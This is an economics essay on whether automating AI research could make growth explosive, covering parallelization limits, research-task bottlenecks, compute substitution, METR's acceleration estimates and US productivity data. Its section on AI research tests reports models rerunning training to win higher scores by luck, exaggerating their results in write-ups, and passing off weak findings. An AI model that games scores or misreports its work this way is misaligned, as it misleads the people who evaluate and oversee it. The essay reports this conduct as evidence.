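Models of explosive growth assume that every doubling of research input speeds up discovery by the same proportion, however much research is already under way. The exponent λ in the idea production function sets that proportion. Some forecasters of AI progress use a λ of 0.7, which means that twice as many researchers find ideas about 1.6 times as fast. This value allows for some wasted effort but puts no limit on how fast discovery can become. A million times as many researchers would find ideas almost 16,000 times as fast, so a decade's worth of discoveries would take less than six hours.

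The historical record can't support extrapolation to a sudden surge in the number of researchers. American research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, slowly enough for laboratories and journals to adapt. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a sudden surge would be different. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results.

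Some steps also have to follow others. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to cut the cost of making robots in a factory. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

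### The capacity to work in parallel

Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the usual models:

effective research input = the smaller of R and P

R is the research input available, and P is the amount that existing tools and organisation can use at once. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that research has been limited more by the supply of researchers than by P. Automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than the ability to organise them.

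The outcome then depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with research input, the usual models hold. If it grows more slowly than research input, but faster than ideas get harder to find, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If P grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

To put numbers on these cases, suppose AI does all the research and its quantity is proportional to the stock of ideas. Let P rise by p% whenever the stock of ideas rises by 1%. For p up to one, growth is explosive if:

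p · λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The table uses the earlier example in which ideas became infinite after 20 years (λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 10% a year). R and P are equal at the start.

| p | Growth of ideas after 10 years | Stock after 10 years (start = 1) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% a year | 4.0 | infinite after 20 years |
| 0.75 | 13% a year | 3.2 | infinite after 40 years |
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 2.7 | steady growth of 10% a year |
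| 0.25 | 8% a year | 2.4 | growth falls towards zero |

After ten years, the economy that will eventually explode has only about 16% more ideas than the one that will grow steadily for ever (3.2 against 2.7). Early data from an automated laboratory might not be enough to tell the two apart.

If λ/(1 − φ) is below one, better software alone still cannot cause an explosion, however well the researchers coordinate. But a ratio above one is no longer sufficient for an explosion, and economists have no good estimate of p.

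More computing power would not remove the problem, because a laboratory still couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters, each of which can only be 0 or 1. It would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and the best choice depends on earlier results.

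### The research tasks that AI can't do

Even perfectly organised AI researchers may be unable to do some of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do some of these tasks and people do the rest. (He is not the Charles Jones of earlier sections, although the two have written about AI together.) For a fixed research budget, the initial speed-up from better AI is:

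speed-up = [s · (n₁/n₀) · m^(−(1 − σ)) + ρ · (1 − s)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here s is machines' initial share of research spending, n₀ and n₁ are the shares of tasks that machines do before and after the change, and m is the factor by which machines become more productive. ρ is the fraction of their tasks that people keep, and σ is the elasticity of substitution across research tasks.

Jones sets s at one-third because labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending. He assumes that machines already do half of the tasks, and sets σ at 0.5 based on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared the contributions of different people, not of people and machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

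With these values, making machines infinitely productive at their current tasks speeds up research by a factor of only 2.25. If they also take over a quarter of people's tasks, the factor is 4, and if they take over 90%, it is 225. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of what people do, however capable it is.

Researchers have begun to measure these quantities in machine learning. Jones points to PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 research papers through 8,316 separately graded steps. The best system in 2025 scored 21%. If AI took over 21% of people's tasks in the field, ρ would be 0.79, and infinitely productive machines would speed up research by a factor of (0.79 × 2/3)^(−2), or 3.6. Reproducing a paper is easier than thinking of one, so 21% may have overstated the share of tasks AI could do at the time, but AI has improved a great deal since.

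The formula applies m to every machine in the laboratory, including the computers that run the experiments. Suppose instead that AI does its new tasks at no cost and the existing equipment stays as it is. The first term in the brackets is then s, and the speed-up is (1/3 + 0.79 × 2/3)^(−2), or 1.35.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if all machines become infinitely productive | Speed-up if existing equipment does not improve |
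|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| 100% | no limit | 9 |

Even when thinking is free and unlimited, as in the last row, research speeds up only ninefold. Each piece of equipment yields three times as much research, and the money saved on salaries buys three times as much equipment. If no extra equipment is available, the speed-up is only threefold.

Fields differ greatly in how much equipment they need. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one step of drug design but did not make the whole process much faster.

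Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields in turn hold back TFP growth across the economy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. He also notes that modest accelerations would still be important. TFP growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 over 150 years, while 2.6% multiplies them by almost 50.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

In AI research, the scarce equipment is mostly computing power. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit 11 times, and data came up in 5 interviews. Some researchers saw the computing limit as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others saw it as a barrier to explosive growth.

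AI researchers with unlimited time to think might need fewer experiments, because they could design each one more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and perhaps only a large experiment can reveal which. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power is below one and the number of chips is fixed, effective research input has an upper limit. Growth could then explode only if φ were above one, in which case a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion too.

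Economists have tried to estimate this elasticity from the budgets of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should shift its spending towards computing. This method gives an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that extra thinking could replace most experiments.

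The result reverses if computing is measured by the number of experiments companies can run near the size of the best current model. Models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen relative to wages, even though each calculation costs less. Companies have still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

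The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments. The second assumption seems closer to how AI companies work, but the data are too poor to settle the question. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so the estimates apply OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio of research computing to training computing to every company and year. This holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second estimate is meant to measure how easily researchers and large experiments can substitute for each other.

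More recent evidence comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the estimate includes other companies' models.

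Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to get far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If growth in computing power has not sped up, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Assuming that thinking and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of one, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

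Cotra's tenfold figure can't test the elasticity, because the calculation assumes a value for it. But METR's estimate makes low values less plausible. If thinking and experiments mattered equally and the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double the rate at which methods improve, unless computing for experiments also grew faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, so computing for experiments may well have grown too. In one model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so if both inputs grow equally, computing accounts for 45% of the speed-up. Allowing for this, Tadepalli reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half. METR is confident that faster growth in computing for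 training does not explain the acceleration, but this is separate from computing for experiments, whose growth Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives rather than its accounts.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared, and notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis behind it.

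### Tests of AI systems as researchers

A company can speed up its research by giving people better tools, but models in which AI researchers multiply require AI that can carry out a whole project alone, which is harder to achieve.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this at Epoch AI. They gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access.

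On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training slower. The figure falls to 15% when results are compared after equal training time and gains from an illegitimate shortcut are excluded. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new and useful their methods were.

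Newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, scored higher but still fell short of the original. The models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

The repeated runs show how research input can rise without producing more useful research. They used chips and raised scores but produced no knowledge. The exaggerated write-ups point to another limit, the time people need to check every claim. If each AI project takes a person a day to check, a laboratory with 50 people can't make use of 10,000 projects a day.

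Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and a separate allowance for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agents' results as they would grade any submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

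Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had more resources than they knew how to use, so R was not the tighter limit in Trammell's terms, and a larger budget would probably not have helped.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a second AI model, working on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

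Such results don't measure λ, since neither study varied the number of agents. They do suggest that λ may depend on what the agents can do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If h is the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach, and people do no further work, then:

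share of improvements still to find = h · e^(−x) + (1 − h)

where x is the amount of agent effort. With h = 0.4, one unit of effort finds 25% of the improvements, two units find 35% and four find 39%. No amount of effort finds more than 40%. The first doubling of agents is valuable and later ones are nearly worthless, which no constant λ can represent. A better model raises h, and progress jumps again.

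Their evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI saved about 1% each. But Kirgis and colleagues list a later project in which agents searched automatically for better settings and reportedly beat the human baseline in the same contest. Unlike the two research papers, however, the contest has a single clear measure of success.

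### Mathematics without experiments

Most of the limits discussed so far do not apply to mathematics. It needs almost no equipment, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. If thinking alone can speed up research, the effect should appear in mathematics first.

AI's ability to solve difficult math problems has improved very quickly. FrontierMath is a set of such problems compiled by Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest group in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% later that year.

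Those problems have known answers, but AI has also solved open ones. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. By the spring of 2026, AI had helped to solve about fifty, and roughly six hundred remained. Tao thought that AI was solving the easiest ones, and that each big advance in the models might solve a few more. Progress came sooner and went further than his view suggests. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced a surge of new results, including solutions to famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

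Separate open problems are well suited to parallel work because a thousand copies of a model can each attempt a different one without coordinating, and little is lost when an attempt fails. For such problems, λ could therefore be close to one until only those the model can't solve remain. This reasoning applies less to a single deep problem, where copies of the same model may all try the same approach, or to building a theory in which each result depends on the last.

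The surge is also better evidence for the value of better models than for the value of more copies. Mathematicians could already run many copies of the earlier models, and Tao's account suggests that those models had solved most of the problems they could. Better models then solved problems that many copies of the earlier ones had not.

Other fields share only some of these conditions. Parts of computer science and software design come close, since researchers can often run a program and see at once whether a new method works. A chemist who asks an AI for a thousand new materials still has to make and test them. On Jones's figures, if AI did 90% of chemists' work at no cost and laboratories stayed the same, research would be about six times as fast. That speedup would be very large by historical standards, but far smaller than in a field that needs no laboratory.

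### Faster, better and more varied researchers

Trammell accepts that AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than large human teams. Without years of training, new copies can start with everything that earlier ones learned and share code and experimental records. They also won't leave to found a competitor. He expects these advantages to bring a large but limited one-time increase in P.

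Even a one-time increase could matter a great deal. A fixed ceiling on P, like a physical limit on ideas, has no effect until research input reaches it. If P started at 100 times the initial research input, the example that reached infinity after 20 years would be unchanged until year 18.

Cotra stresses that making every researcher ten times as fast is worth more than hiring ten times as many, because it also shortens work that must be done in sequence. Someone who needs ten days of thought between two experiments would need only one day. The experiments would take as long as before unless chips also got faster, so faster researchers help most where thinking causes the delay.

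AI researchers can also improve in quality, by getting better at choosing which ideas to pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models quality and number separately. Better software lets a given stock of chips run more AI researchers, while more capable models make each of them better. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if the return to research is high enough for both quality and number. Improving quality alone is not enough, because a fixed number of AI researchers has the same effect as a human population that has stopped growing.

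Diversity could also raise P. Today's AI systems are much less varied than human teams, since copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Mixing existing models may not be enough, since the two that failed in similar ways in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came from different companies. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, and Trammell expects developers to eventually build AI teams more varied than human ones.

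He also proposes an experiment to measure how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would help to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of the problem getting harder. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly P can rise. The results would probably be too optimistic for research as a whole, because agents do best on problems with a single measure of success.

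## What productivity statistics show so far

AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming has not yet clearly shown up in American productivity figures. Labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, and most headlines about an AI productivity boom refer to that measure. TFP has grown more slowly. Adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, it fell slightly in the year to mid-2026.

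### Output per hour and TFP since the pandemic

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for TFP and the Bureau's matching series for labour productivity give these annual growth rates:

| Year | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

In 2021, TFP grew almost twice as fast as output per hour. Hours worked jumped by 5.5% as businesses reopened, so capital per hour of work fell. Since 2023, output per hour has grown faster than TFP, as it usually does.

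The latest official estimate of TFP growth, 0.8% for 2025, is preliminary and below the long-run average of 1.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) attributes 0.9 percentage points of that year's growth in output per hour to capital deepening and 0.4 to a more skilled workforce. Capital input grew by 2.7%, about the same as in the previous four years, so the data-centre boom had not yet made the total capital stock grow unusually fast. Capital per hour rose mainly because hours grew by only 0.4%.

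Recent productivity growth rates depend heavily on the starting year. From 2022 to 2025, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year and TFP by 1.3%. Starting one year earlier, in 2021, reduces these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Because 2022 was a bad year for productivity, part of the growth since then is recovery. From 2019 to 2025, TFP grew by 1.0% a year, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6%. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.4%. Single quarters are poor guides to the trend. In the third quarter of 2025, output per hour in the business sector grew at a rate of 4.6%, but two quarters later it hardly grew.

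### Adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and machines

Ordinary TFP figures rise when firms use their staff and machines more intensively, even without better technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly series that tries to remove this effect. In the four quarters to mid-2026, ordinary TFP in the business sector grew by 1.1%. More intensive use of labour and capital accounted for about 1.5 percentage points, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. Output per hour still rose by about 2%.

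Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, used this series to compare the recent pickup with earlier periods:

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Adjusted TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point after 2022, but adjusted TFP growth rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the rest came from capital deepening and more intensive use of existing resources. Firms cannot keep increasing that intensity indefinitely, so that part of the pickup should fade.

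The adjustment is uncertain. Adjusted TFP fell at an annualised rate of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, which is probably too fast to reflect a real decline in how efficiently American firms produce. The direction of adjusted TFP over several years is informative, but the quarterly figures are mostly noise.

Errors in measured hours could also affect both measures. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes speculation that the benchmark employment data miss unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If true hours grew half a percentage point a year faster than recorded, growth in output per hour would be overstated by half a point and TFP growth by about 0.3 points. The error in TFP growth would then exceed the increase in adjusted TFP growth since 2022, though nobody has shown that the error is that large.

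### Whether AI caused the pickup

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. The paper appeared in November 2026, but they did most of the analysis in June, so it largely leaves out the second half of the year.

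Li's comparison of industries supports their assessment. If AI were driving the pickup, the industries that use it most should account for a growing share of productivity growth. Professional services contributed more in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, but the information, finance and education industries, which also use AI heavily, did not.

More recent data look different for the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. In the whole economy, output per worker rose by 2.2%. If the sector produces about 6% of national output, its extra 6 percentage points of growth would add almost 0.4 points to national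 labour productivity growth. Half of that year came after the period Li studied, so both findings could be right.

The 13.7% is still weak evidence of faster TFP growth. Data centres need a lot of equipment and few employees, so building more of them raises output per worker in the sector even if efficiency stays the same.

*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, a St. Louis Fed speech, cites research by the bank's economists showing that productivity has risen in occupations where AI use has spread. The speech adds that a lasting rise in national productivity growth is not yet clear.

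Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. Ma (2026) reported in February, in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that Brynjolfsson thought productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI starts to pay off. He based this on labour productivity, at a time when output was growing steadily and employers were adding few workers.

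The official figures published the following month do not fit this well. Growth in output per hour fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, and TFP growth fell by almost half. Labour productivity growth in 2025 was well above the 1.5% average of 2007 to 2019, but so was growth in the two previous years. The data therefore support a pickup that began before 2025. The strong third quarter of 2026 is slight evidence for Brynjolfsson's case, which would be much stronger after several more such quarters.

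Productivity gains have to reach somebody as income, so pay and profits offer another check. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 0.7%, much less than output per hour. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. One would expect these changes if machines were taking over work, but also if firms had raised prices faster than costs, and inflation was indeed well above the central bank's target.

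### The comparison with the 1990s

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and calculates the probability of each from past data. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period is 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. Adjusted TFP declined in early 2026, which would presumably lower the 21% figure.

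The same gap appeared at the start of the computer boom. From about mid-1996, labour productivity grew faster than TFP as firms invested heavily in computers. When the bank's economists gave their model only the data up to 1997, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic signal, but neither measure was conclusive. Today the late 1990s look like an obvious boom, partly because the model now includes data from the years that followed, and partly because statisticians have revised the figures.

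This precedent shows that weak TFP growth today does not rule out a boom. But it is poor evidence that one is coming, because it is a case where the investment surge is known to have paid off. If firms invested heavily in a technology that turned out to be disappointing, output per hour would also grow faster than TFP for the first few years.

### Investment that statisticians don't count

TFP growth could also be low because firms are preparing to use AI. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this mechanism in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their data. This work has lasting value, but accountants mostly treat it as an ordinary expense, so measured output falls while people do it. Once the work produces benefits, output rises with no recorded input to explain the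 gain.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year with constant hours and capital. For three years, firms divert resources worth 2 units a year to reorganising around AI. Each unit invested adds 0.2 units to output every year afterwards. This is an ordinary return on such an investment, so true TFP never changes.

| Year | Uncounted investment | Return on earlier investment | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
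|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 98.4 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 98.8 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0% |

Measured TFP is too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape. Most of the 2.4% jump in year 4 occurs because people stop reorganising and go back to producing output that statisticians count. Only 0.4 points come from new returns. A harvest phase can therefore look like faster technological progress even when the technology is no better than the year before.

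With hours and ordinary capital constant, the general rule is roughly:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − rise in uncounted investment + rise in the returns from it

Uncounted investment and its returns are both expressed as percentages of output. The investment lowers measured growth only while its percentage keeps rising. A constant percentage does not lower growth, however large it is.

As a rough estimate from this rule, uncounted investment would have to rise by at least 1.5% of output to hide half a point of true TFP growth every year for three years. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $450 billion a year, and more if the earlier investment has begun to pay off. This would be a lot of retraining and reorganisation for a country where most firms make little use of AI, though it is possible.

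Uncounted investment may have made official TFP much too low in the past. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market valuations of firms' investment in computers to estimate the uncounted investment connected with hardware and software. They estimated that correcting for it would raise American TFP 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. This assumes that investors valued the firms correctly, which is a risky assumption for technology shares.

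The J-curve is hard to test on AI because it can fit almost any TFP figure. Slow growth can be interpreted as the initial dip and fast growth as the later rise. Testing it requires separate evidence on how much firms spend on reorganisation. If that spending is still increasing, as low use of AI among firms would suggest, the later rise has not begun in most of the economy and official figures probably understate TFP growth slightly.

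### From more code to more software

Programming should be the easiest place to find gains, since programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

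These figures don't show whether the firm's products became twice as good. Developers who have a target for pull requests can meet it by splitting one change into two. Reversals also reveal only the changes that cause trouble, not those that work but that nobody needed.

In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

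A gain can shrink this much when the faster step is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.36/2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77 of the original, and a team can produce 30% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The steps that stay slow are weak links within a single team. The 36% is chosen to match the result, and other explanations are possible, such as developers using AI for experiments they never meant to release.

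The disappointing downloads suggest that users' limited time to try new programs is a further constraint outside the firm. A new release may mostly draw people away from an older one. Free downloads are a poor measure of value, though, and a release that fixes a security flaw is useful even if it attracts no new users.

For TFP, the number of releases matters less than the value of the software relative to the labour and computing used to make it. If a company used AI to make the same software with half the staff, TFP would rise even though releases would not. The effect on TFP therefore can't be measured from coding activity or releases without data on hours, costs and prices. But a forecaster who used a 180% gain in coding to calculate total cost savings would overstate the effect, unless AI also sped up the rest of the work.

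### Whether AI is the kind of technology that keeps raising growth

Small effects so far would matter less if AI were one of the few technologies that raise productivity for decades. An ordinary innovation raises growth only until everyone who wants it has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, examine two types of technology with longer-lasting effects. A general purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads widely, leads to related inventions and keeps improving. An invention in the method of invention, such as the microscope, makes research more efficient.

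Researchers have found that generative AI fits the description of a general purpose technology fairly well. Estimates of its spread vary widely. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey reported 88% a few months earlier, because its sample contained many large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Related inventions include software agents that can test and correct code on their own. The technology also keeps getting cheaper. One graphics chip cost $349 in 2007, while another cost $299 in 2024 and did about 50 times as many calculations a second.

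Their evidence that AI improves research is thinner. Scientists and programmers use it heavily, and since 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned it in connection with research, but neither fact shows that researchers discover more with it. AI-related patents rose by 50%, but they reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are much better evidence, although they come from a field that needs no laboratories.

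Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity growth but are very uncertain about its size and timing. They warn that about fifty years passed between the invention of the transistor and a surge in productivity from computing. They also note that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of AI, are already part of the productivity trend. As those gains fade, generative AI has to replace them before growth can rise. If AI added half a percentage point to annual TFP growth while older technologies contributed half a point less, TFP growth would not change, and an observer might wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

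### What the figures can rule out

The data rule out the claim that AI has already transformed national productivity. If AI had added 2 points to TFP growth in 2025, everything else would have had to reduce TFP by 1.2%. Fading older technologies and reorganisation that the statistics don't count could hide part of such an effect, but are unlikely to hide all of it. The rise in output per hour since 2022 is also a poor measure of AI's contribution, because most of that rise came from other sources.

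Productivity statistics so far do not rule out much slower or much faster future growth. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the level of TFP by about 0.3%, which is too small to detect in figures that change by a percentage point or more from year to year. Even in their extreme scenario, most of the acceleration comes after 2027.

The same problem affects the dispute over cost savings. Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and Aghion and Bunel's implies 0.68. Suppose other influences make TFP growth vary by about 1 point from year to year, which is less than it has varied since 2021. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points. The gap of 0.61 points between the forecasts would take about eleven years to exceed two standard errors, even if economists knew exactly how fast TFP would have grown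 without AI.

For some time, therefore, national TFP figures alone will not show whether AI's effects are small, delayed by reorganisation or offset by weakness elsewhere. Comparing firms could give an earlier answer. If reorganisation is hiding the gains, TFP should dip and then rise at the firms that reorganised earliest, with neither change at similar firms that waited. If scarce tasks are the main limit, gains should level off even at the early firms once they finish reorganising.
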